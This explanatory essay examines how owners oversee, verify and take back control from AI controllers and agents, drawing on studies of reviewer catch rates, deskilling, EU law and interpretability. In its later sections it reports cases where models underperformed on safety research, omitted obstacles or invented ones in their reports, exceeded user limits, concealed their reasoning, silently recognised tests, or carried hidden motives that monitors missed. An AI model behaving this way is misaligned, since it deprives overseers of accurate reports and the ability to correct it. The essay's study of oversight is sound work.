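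An owner can often control only the agents inside its own organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those that several organisations share. In a shared system, a company can cancel its own agent's credentials, but it can't shut down a supplier's agent that is already acting on an earlier request. For that, it needs an agreement with the supplier that covers cancellation.

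### When withdrawal costs too much

An owner may be able to revoke an agent's authority and still not do it, because the business can no longer run without the agent. Let $S$ be what the agent saves in a year, $H$ the harm it is expected to cause in that year, and $C$ the cost of going back to working without it. An owner who considers only money and looks one year ahead will withdraw the agent if

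$$H > S + C.$$

If the agent saves $120,000 and going back is free, the owner withdraws it once the expected harm exceeds $120,000. If going back costs another $120,000 in hiring, training and lost business, the owner keeps the agent until the expected harm exceeds $240,000.

Lost skill is one reason control can be hard to take back. Ferris and Bonilla cite an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when they had to extend the work without the agent. They also cite a developer who said a week's output had grown from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000. Anyone who takes over from the agent may therefore be left with a lot of code that nobody has read.

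Taking control back from a model is harder once the manual procedures have been discarded. A shop whose suppliers' phone numbers and order deadlines are only in the agent's notes can't simply return to ordering by hand. Crane says that some of PocketOS's customers can't operate without its software, so even a 30-hour outage is serious for them. The Eurasia Review piece recommends that operators practise running essential functions without the AI. Such practice also shows owners how hard it would be to go back, which they would otherwise learn only in an emergency.

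Anyone who relies on a single supplier can lose access at a bad moment, as when Anthropic briefly suspended two of its models for everyone. The operator of the healthcare platform consulted models from three companies on difficult decisions, but built and reviewed the software only with Anthropic's. Losing access to those models would have interrupted development but not necessarily stopped the live platform. Her written rulebook and task lists would probably have helped another company's agent take over. An agent that runs the daily operation is harder to replace, because the work stops as soon as the agent is unavailable.

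### Where operators withhold the keys

For now, the EU's AI Act leaves most of these choices to operators. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most of the Act's duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, which many agents aren't, and that the EU has delayed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

American nuclear plants have adopted AI quickly but given it few permissions. Atomic Canyon (2026) announced in August that its assistant, NIVA, was available across the North American fleet. NIVA searches technical and regulatory documents and past operating experience, and answers questions with citations to the original records. The company calls this "operational use", but NIVA doesn't control a reactor. IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, which summarises an October IEEE Spectrum report, says that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors have had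 the chance to use AI in their operations and that most have accepted. Much of the demand comes from paperwork, since plants must document their compliance and their response to every potential problem.

Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told the magazine that AI won't make decisions about running plants in the short or long term, because of the regulation and risk. But 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* describes a December 2025 symposium where speakers, including a US Department of Energy official, presented a future in which AI designs, builds and runs nuclear plants. Atomic Canyon is already developing a smaller step, a troubleshooting feature that will guide staff through technical questions, which moves NIVA from finding documents towards proposing actions. Amazon's trouble with the old wiki suggests that staff will then need to check the advice as well as keep control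 of the plant.

Finnish industry is similarly cautious about the networks that connect its production machines, where a bad change can halt production or endanger people. Timo Lindfors, who runs the network business of the IT company Advania, told ETN that operators want the AI to explain what it plans to do, why, and with what risks. Many critical sites already require a second expert to check changes that a person makes, and Lindfors wants equivalent control over AI, including a plan for reversing each change before the AI makes it. The site would still lose any production halted before the network's settings were restored.

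Lindfors knows of no Finnish industrial site where AI changes the network without human approval. He expects operators to start with tasks whose effects they can contain, and to loosen the limits as those tasks succeed. Later, a monitoring system could detect damage from one AI's mistake, and a second AI could reverse the change. That would be faster than waiting for an engineer, but the second AI would also need write access to the live network. If it misclassified normal activity as a fault, it could cause the same kind of disruption that the automatic repair caused on the healthcare platform.

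## Can people supervise a system that acts faster than they can follow?

A controller that acts every five minutes, like the one that cools Google's data centres, makes 288 decisions a day. If a person spends two minutes checking each decision before it takes effect, the checks take 9.6 hours, which is longer than a normal working day. Because the decisions continue overnight, the owner needs several shifts of people, who never have more than three minutes between checks for other work. One person could just about check two such controllers at once, but would fall further behind every hour with three.

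Many systems act much faster than people can follow. The neural networks on the DIII-D tokamak typically complete a cycle in 20 milliseconds, so nobody could approve their commands one by one. Even at a manageable pace, approving commands is tedious, which is partly why Google's operators suggested giving the AI direct control.

Owners therefore stop approving every action and rely on sampling, alarms or exceptions. With sampling, a person checks a small share of the decisions, usually afterwards. Checking 5% of 288 decisions takes about half an hour a day, but nobody checks the other 95%. With alarms, software alerts a person when a reading looks abnormal, so this method catches only problems that a sensor can register. With exceptions, the controller handles routine cases alone and refers the rest to a person, so someone must decide beforehand what counts as routine.

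Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, works out how much checking is enough. Suppose an agent gets a share $s$ of its outputs right. A reviewer checks a random share $r$ of the outputs and fixes a share $c$ of the errors among them. The share that ends up right is

$$s + (1-s)\,c\,r.$$

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55% of the time, the reviewer fixes 65% of the errors in the outputs they check, and the owner wants 80% of the outputs to be right. The reviewer must check at least 85% of them to meet that target, and checking everything would bring the share of correct outputs only to 84%. If the agent were right 79% of the time, checking about 7% would be enough. Checking a sample can therefore close a small gap in quality but not a large one, unless something helps the reviewer find the errors.

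Review can also hide how weak an agent is, which Azevedo calls masking. If an agent is right two-thirds of the time and a reviewer who checks everything fixes 70% of the errors, 90% of the finished work is right. An owner who looks only at the finished work may decide that the agent no longer needs a reviewer, but without one, only 67% of the work is right. The Stockholm café's baristas masked their AI manager's mistakes when they bought pastries it had failed to order in time. To avoid masking, the owner has to score the agent's decisions before anyone corrects them.

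Azevedo's agents and reviewers are hypothetical. In practice, the hardest number to know is $c$, the share of errors that a reviewer catches.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether people refuse dangerous commands when a coding agent asks for approval. Before the change, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

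Anthropic's totals also show how often the person and the check agreed.

| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check let it through | 6 | 110 |

Adding a person to the automated check would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. People refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it let through, where an owner would need them most.

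One likely reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Another is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue made them worse, but it can't be the main reason, since even fresh testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands.

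Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an environment where they couldn't damage anything of their own. People may take more care with their own files. But outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. The 97% doesn't prove carelessness by itself, since most of the approved commands are probably harmless.

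Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, a far higher share than for permission requests. People seem to read plans because they come up less often and describe something the user cares about. Some rejections may reflect taste, so 39% isn't the rate at which users catch errors. Still, a plant operator might do better to review the AI's schedule for the day than its 288 setpoints, as long as software then holds the controller to that schedule.

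Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety software flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In August 2026 the company made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense if such changes are rare enough to examine properly, but the experiment gives no evidence that people would catch many more of the bad ones.

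### What happens to an operator who stops operating?

Automation also leaves operators out of practice, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 and called an irony of automation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) take it up in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to take over when something goes wrong, but operators used to stay in practice by doing that routine work. As the automation improves, they run the plant less often, and the cases they do have to handle are harder. An operator who used to adjust the cooling every day might now do so twice a year, both times in an emergency.

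The operator also loses situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening in a system and understanding what it implies. For example, an operator who takes over a cooling plant because of an alarm has to find out, while the temperature climbs, that one pump is sluggish and that the load is about to rise. They would already know this if they had been running the plant all morning.

The best-known evidence that using AI can erode people's skills comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The software only advises, so these doctors still got more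 practice than an operator who hands over control. Once introduced, it was on for some dates and off for others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
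| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The last row of the table is a reason for caution. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which such software raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. Yet the Polish doctors found adenomas less often with the software than they had before they started using it. Perhaps they had got worse and the software made up about half the loss. But the later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more people off their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Researchers can adjust for differences between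 patients only if someone recorded them. Zhou also notes that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

Three months is a very short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill, so if the effect is real, a lapse of attention seems a likelier cause. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on the software made the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it.

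A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used detection software, while they used it, and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using the software and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors improved while using it, but showed no lasting gain or loss once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

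The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the effect may fade once the AI is gone, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. The Norwegian estimate's confidence interval is also wide enough to include a fall of about 5 points among the experienced doctors. An operator who takes over from a failed AI controller is closer to the Polish doctors' position, because the AI was in daily use until it failed.

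### Do agents make their supervisors worse?

Mitchell and colleagues think that AI agents strengthen Bainbridge's irony, and sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to supervise an agent while doing their own work. The agent produces reasoning, plans and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over time, people do less of the underlying work and become less able to judge it.

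Training could make this worse. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that a model did well. A tired supervisor tends to approve a plan that reads smoothly, so a model that learns from those approvals may get better at writing smooth plans than correct ones. This is another example of Goodhart's law, with approval as the metric. Mitchell and colleagues present this effect as a possibility and don't measure it in a deployed system.

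Proposed changes cover both the software and how organisations use it. Supervisors could write down their own decision before they see the agent's, so that the agent's choice doesn't sway them. The agent could present related actions together for a single review. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also drop output targets that penalise careful checking, and make sure the person who approves an action doesn't profit from it.

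Their most useful proposal may be the canary, a known error that an organisation plants in the agent's output to see whether the supervisor notices. Anthropic's experiment in effect gave each tester one canary. An owner could use canaries to estimate $c$, but would need many of them. A supervisor who catches 5 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The planted errors must also never reach the live system. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could misuse the results to judge staff.

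Practicing without AI reduces the savings from using it, by about a tenth if people run a plant by hand one day in ten. It's unclear how much practice is enough. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that deskilling has no established solution yet.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, including the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent's user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The Norwegian trial gives the objection some support, at least for software that only advises.

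Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs would help but wouldn't solve the problem, because they require the same attention that supervisors lack. An explanation can also be wrong, or persuade people to trust an action they should have questioned. Mitchell and colleagues also dispute the claim that better-aligned models won't need supervision, because nobody has yet shown this and models trained on human approval inherit the weaknesses of the people who gave it.

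Anthropic's experiment supports part of their diagnosis, since the testers got worse as the session went on. But they were poor supervisors from the start, and the automated check did far better. For short, frequent decisions like these, sending supervisors very few decisions may matter more than keeping them sharp. Mitchell and colleagues would partly agree, since they also recommend automated checks and want to save people's attention for decisions that need judgement.

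### The case for intervening less often

Experienced users may supervise agents better by approving fewer actions and interrupting more often. In February 2026 Anthropic published data on how people use Claude Code. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

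This fits the later experiment quite well. If people who approve every step catch only about one dangerous command in seven, they lose little by no longer approving each one, and may gain if they use the time to watch for signs of trouble.

But the data show how often people interrupted, not how many mistakes they caught. Someone may interrupt because they have changed their mind, and nobody knows how many errors passed without an interruption. People who reach 750 sessions are also those for whom the agent worked well, and they may give it different tasks. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reprinted in The Greek Courier, 2026) that part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing a default setting to suit themselves.

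According to a summary of the data by jc-aiwiki, the median turn lasts 45 seconds, though the very longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user who checks the screen every few minutes will therefore see most turns only after they have ended. This is often fine for code, because a developer can usually restore the previous version, but not for irreversible actions.

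### What European law asks of overseers

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act will require companies to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, interpret its output, and override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop it in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar.

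Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For a controller that acts every five minutes, good alarms and a tested way to stop safely could be enough.

None of this applies yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure and employment, according to the National Law Review. Under *Article 113* of the amended Act, they will apply from August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists delays in preparing technical standards as one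 reason for the postponement.

The amendment also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether some systems count as high-risk. Its preamble excludes AI intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation, and the provider decides what the system is intended for. A controller sold only to cut cooling bills might therefore fall outside Article 14, even if a bad setpoint could overheat the building.

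An agent like the one that runs the Stockholm café might instead be covered because it hires staff. The café's agent interviewed and chose the baristas, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes agents that screen job applicants as high-risk. Ordering supplies such as eggs and rubber gloves wouldn't put it in that category. The paper also notes that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

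Article 14 addresses automation bias by requiring that overseers be enabled to remain aware of it, but awareness may not help much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors despite their training in AI literacy. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and doesn't expressly require anyone to measure that share.

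Critics object that an overseer who can't prevent failures only takes the blame for them. Anthropic's testers approved about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands. In a real company, each approval would be logged under a person's name, and an investigator could easily conclude that the person was at fault. Tomašev and colleagues warn that some firms may intend this, but it can also happen unintentionally, for example when a company keeps adding to the controllers one person supervises.

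This is a good argument against nominal oversight, but a weaker one against having an overseer. Someone still needs the authority to stop the system, and the people it harms need someone who can answer for it. An overseer's share of the blame should depend on what they could realistically have prevented. The Act helps a little, because it requires organisations to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A supervisor who had a clear warning, enough time and a working stop button can fairly be blamed for ignoring the warning. But if a manager told a supervisor to check every action of three controllers that each act every five minutes, the manager would be more to blame, because each five minutes of actions would take six minutes to check.

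## Can an opaque system be verified while it keeps changing?

An owner who can't follow every decision can still test a controller and count its failures. But the results apply to the version tested, and an improvement loop keeps replacing that version. The more often the owner updates the controller, the less evidence there is about the version currently in use.

Zhu and Cai treat a test result as evidence about the whole system, including the harness, so a system can have a new version without a new model. On this view, each of the three changes Anthropic made to Claude Code in March and April 2026 produced a new version, and a customer who had tested the agent in February had tested a different system from the one running after those changes.

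### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose a controller fails in a share $p$ of its decisions, and each decision is independent of the others. The chance of $n$ decisions in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

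This is the rule of three: $n$ independent trials without a failure put the failure rate below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence.

To show that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 decisions, the owner needs 30,000 decisions without a failure. At 288 decisions a day, this takes about 104 days. Few improvement loops would go that long between updates.

| Time between updates | Decisions per version | Failure rate that a clean record rules out |
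|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 288 | Above 1 in 96 |
| 1 week | 2,016 | Above about 1 in 670 |
| 30 days | 8,640 | Above 1 in 2,880 |
| 104 days | 29,952 | Above about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 year | 105,120 | Above about 1 in 35,000 |

After a perfect week, the controller could still have a fault that causes three failures a week on average.

Good controllers often fail such a strict test. A controller that fails on average once in 20,000 decisions fails half as often as the owner allows, but it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 decisions. After one failure, the owner needs about 47,400 decisions in total, or 165 days of operation, to show with the same confidence that the controller meets the requirement.

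The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the alarms catch only half of them, the owner needs 60,000 decisions without an alarm, or 208 days. A broken alarm records no failures, so the owner also has to test the alarms, as the operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case study did.

The weakest assumption is that the decisions are independent. A cooling plant makes nearly the same decision repeatedly on a mild afternoon, so 288 of them may reveal little more than one would. If failures depend on conditions that last all day, 104 clean days count as only 104 trials, and the owner can rule out only failures that occur on more than about one day in 35. That limit applies only to the kinds of days the test included, and a test that starts on 1 January ends in mid-April, before any summer heat.

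### Does the evidence carry over to the next version?

Starting from zero after every update is too strict, because most updates leave most decisions unchanged. The new version can fail either where it agrees with the old one or where it differs, so

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + d,$$

where $d$ is the share of decisions in which the new version makes a different choice and that choice is a failure.

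To estimate $d$, the owner can feed 30,000 past situations to both versions and examine only the cases where their choices differ. If there are 300, at two minutes each, this takes ten hours instead of 104 days. If all 300 new choices are sound, the rule of three puts $d$ below 1 in 10,000. Adding this to the old version's limit of 1 in 10,000 gives a limit of 1 in 5,000 for the new one, with at least 90% confidence.

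But the limits add up if each version is compared only with its predecessor, and after ten updates the total is about 1 in 900. The owner can avoid this by comparing every version with the one that went through the long test, as long as the two still mostly agree. The method also requires someone who can recognise a bad choice without seeing its consequences, and it covers only situations like those in the records.

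Large updates to language models are harder to compare this way because they can change almost every output, and some qualities may get worse while others improve. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, and less reliable when explaining what it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI did release, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to an OpenAI document quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Customers would therefore have had less reason to trust its reports than the older model's.

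A system can also perform well on average while failing at some kinds of work. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on safety research tasks without telling users. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* explains that the company gave the model pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the task was presented as research on AI capabilities, and about 10% when it was presented as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, according to the OpenAI report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was underperforming strategically, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation.

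If the affected tasks made up 5% of a company's work, the overall completion rate would fall only from 16% to 15.7%. Separate scores for each kind of task would show the gap, but each score would rest on less evidence. Splitting 30,000 clean decisions equally among 20 kinds of task leaves 1,500 for each, enough to rule out only failure rates above 1 in 500. The owner also has to know which kinds to compare. OpenAI examined this kind of task because its researchers had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist.

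### Testing a version before it acts

A simulator can produce 30,000 decisions in an afternoon, and it can combine a heatwave with a broken pump, which the owner wouldn't risk in a real plant. Yokogawa used a simulator before its controllers took over at the Fadhili gas plant. But a clean record shows only that failures are rare in the simulator. If its designers left out a valve that sticks in cold weather, more runs won't show how the controller handles one.

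Running the new version in parallel avoids this problem. It receives live readings from the real plant and records what it would do, while the old version stays in control. The owner can see whether the new version crashes, issues impossible commands or chooses different actions from the old one during a real heatwave. But the test doesn't show what those actions would have caused. If the new version would have let the room warm up at noon, its next decision should be based on a warmer room, but its readings come from a room that the old version has kept cool.

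Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate those missing effects from records of what earlier operators did. For each recorded decision $i$, let $x_i$ be the situation, $a_i$ the action and $r_i$ the result, such as the money saved. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)$ be the probability that the old operators would choose that action in that situation, and $\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)$ the same probability for the new controller. The estimated average result under the new controller is

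$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)}\,r_i.$$

The fraction is called an importance weight. It gives more weight to actions the new controller would take more often than the operators did.

Suppose the operators held a plant's cooling water at 7 degrees in 900 of 1,000 recorded hours and at 9 degrees in the other 100, choosing at random. A new controller would always choose 9. The hours at 7 degrees get a weight of zero, and each hour at 9 gets a weight of $1/0.1 = 10$. The estimate is therefore the average result of the 100 hours at 9 degrees. It is a fair estimate, but it uses only a tenth of the records.

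If the new controller would choose 11 degrees, the method fails. No recorded hour used that setting, so every weight is zero, and the formula gives an estimate of zero whether 11 degrees would halve the energy bill or overheat the servers. Engineers can extrapolate from 7 and 9 degrees, but then they are relying on their assumptions about the plant as well as on its records. Gains often come from untried settings, because experienced operators have usually adopted the best of the settings they have tried.

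Real operators don't choose at random either. If they used 9 degrees mainly on cool days, that setting will look cheaper than it is, unless the records include whatever the operators based their choice on. Matching records also become rarer when each decision affects later ones, because a whole sequence of actions has to match. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 12 actions an hour. If the operators would have made the same choice half the time, only one recorded hour in 4,096 would match all 12, or about two hours in a full year of records.

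Someone has to try untried actions to learn about them. In a staged rollout, the owner can do this while limiting the new version's authority, for example by letting it run one plant for a week within a runtime check. A week without failures doesn't rule out an average of three failures a week, so this stage makes sense only if the owner could tolerate that many at one plant. The next stage might cover 15 plants, which together make 30,240 decisions a week. If failures were independent, one week without any would be enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, which would take 104 days at a single plant. But 15 plants in the same region share weather and software, so a hidden fault could affect all of them on the same afternoon. Choosing plants in different climates makes the evidence stronger and such a joint failure less likely.

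### What looking inside can add

Engineers who rely on counting failures can find a fault only after it has caused a failure. If they could see why a model acts as it does, they might find the fault earlier and be able to tell whether an update had removed it.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one attempt to translate a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, into words. The tool uses two further copies of the model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, but it does not directly reward them for being true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of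 training, the rebuilt numbers capture 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

The tool has still helped engineers find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions of its activations referred to a Russian-speaking user well before any Russian appeared in the answer. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. Once engineers know the cause, they can correct the data and look for other behaviour the same examples might have produced.

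Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared what the model wrote with what influenced it. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without that line and almost always gave an even one with it. It never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned the edited text back into numbers and used the difference to adjust the model's activations. This made odd answers much more common, which is good evidence that the descriptions had captured something that affected the answer.

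In another test, the user asked the model to do a sum with a software tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different answer, apparently because it had already worked out the sum itself. That did no harm, but a plant controller that ignored a sensor and reported as if it had used the reading would mislead its supervisor, even if its own estimate was usually better.

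The tool also raises doubts about tests in simulators. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the tool's descriptions suggested that in 16% of runs Claude recognised it was being tested, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and less than 1% in real conversations. If a model recognises a test, passing it may not show how the model behaves when it controls a real plant.

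However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions contain false statements "at a substantial rate". Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the tool named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims are more reliable when they describe general themes rather than details, or when they recur over several words of the text. Researchers can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but they have no such check for most claims about why the model acted.

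Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motive and had automated auditors look for it. They identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with the tool, compared with less than 3% without it, so a failed search is weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. Twenty independent attempts would succeed at least once in 92 to 96% of cases, but attempts with the same tool tend to miss the same things, and an auditor with twenty different answers wouldn't know which one was right. Using the tool to read every step of a long task is also impractical, because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation. The tool learns to read one model's activations, so an owner would have to retrain or at least recheck it after a substantial update to the model.

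These tools matter more as models' written reasoning becomes less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026), OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than its predecessors to conceal or disguise its reasoning, though it can't yet do so consistently on harder problems. Written reasoning may therefore stay useful longer for difficult control work than for routine decisions, which make up most of a controller's day.

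Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, Lindsey wrote in an update published on 3 December. Anthropic already runs monitors based on turning internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team made a similar move from full reverse-engineering to practical problems, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

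Some researchers are more optimistic about full understanding. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons in large models have one main job, contrary to the common view that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers the result important but some of the reaction to it overblown. Even if Cammarata is right, engineers would still have to work out how millions of neurons combine to produce one decision. A list of the neurons' jobs would help, but it wouldn't by itself explain why a controller chose 9 degrees.

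### Approving the changes in advance

Medical regulators have dealt with changing software for years. Traditional approval assumes that a device does not change after the regulator examines it, as *Predetermined Change Control Plans* points out. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a different approach for AI devices in 2019 and issued final guidance on it in 2024, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

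Under this approach, the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* adds that the plan must state what results a change has to achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance sets out which changes still need a new application.

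The plans were still uncommon in 2024. Of the 168 devices using machine learning that the FDA authorised that year, 28 (16.7%) had a plan, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

Fibresolve was recently updated under such a plan. It analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 when that information is missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Staff of IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve, helped write the study.

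The plan required version 2 to meet the original device's targets by detecting more than 30% of the patients with the disease and correctly clearing more than 80% of those without it. It also couldn't be more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. Version 2 detected 44.6% of the patients with the disease, compared with 41.0% for version 1, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the others, compared with 86.6%. The versions disagreed on only ten patients. The published rates imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine, so the test shows that version 2 is not much worse but doesn't establish that it is better.

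A margin of 10 points is generous for a device that detects 41% of cases. If manufacturers compared each update only with the one before, a few updates could make a device much worse even if each one passed the test. The fixed targets prevent this, as does comparing each update with the version the FDA originally authorised.

A cooling plant's owner could copy much of this by writing down which changes the loop may make, what each new version must achieve and when to return to the old one. But Fibresolve advises doctors and has had only one such update since its authorisation in 2024. An improvement loop might produce a new version every night. If the owner tested every version on the same 300 cases, some would pass by luck, as Hu and Tang found with language models that rewrite their own instructions. The sample is also far too small to detect rare failures, because even a perfect result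 would rule out only error rates above 1%.

### Are good outcomes enough without an explanation?

One view is that an owner needs to know only whether a system works. Doctors could judge the bionic pancreas by its users' blood sugar without following its calculations. Explanations can also be wrong, while a fair comparison measures what the owner cares about. OpenAI's researchers found the gap in Astra's work when they noticed poor results and then ran matched tests. OpenAI's monitors, some of which read the model's written reasoning, had mostly failed to detect it.

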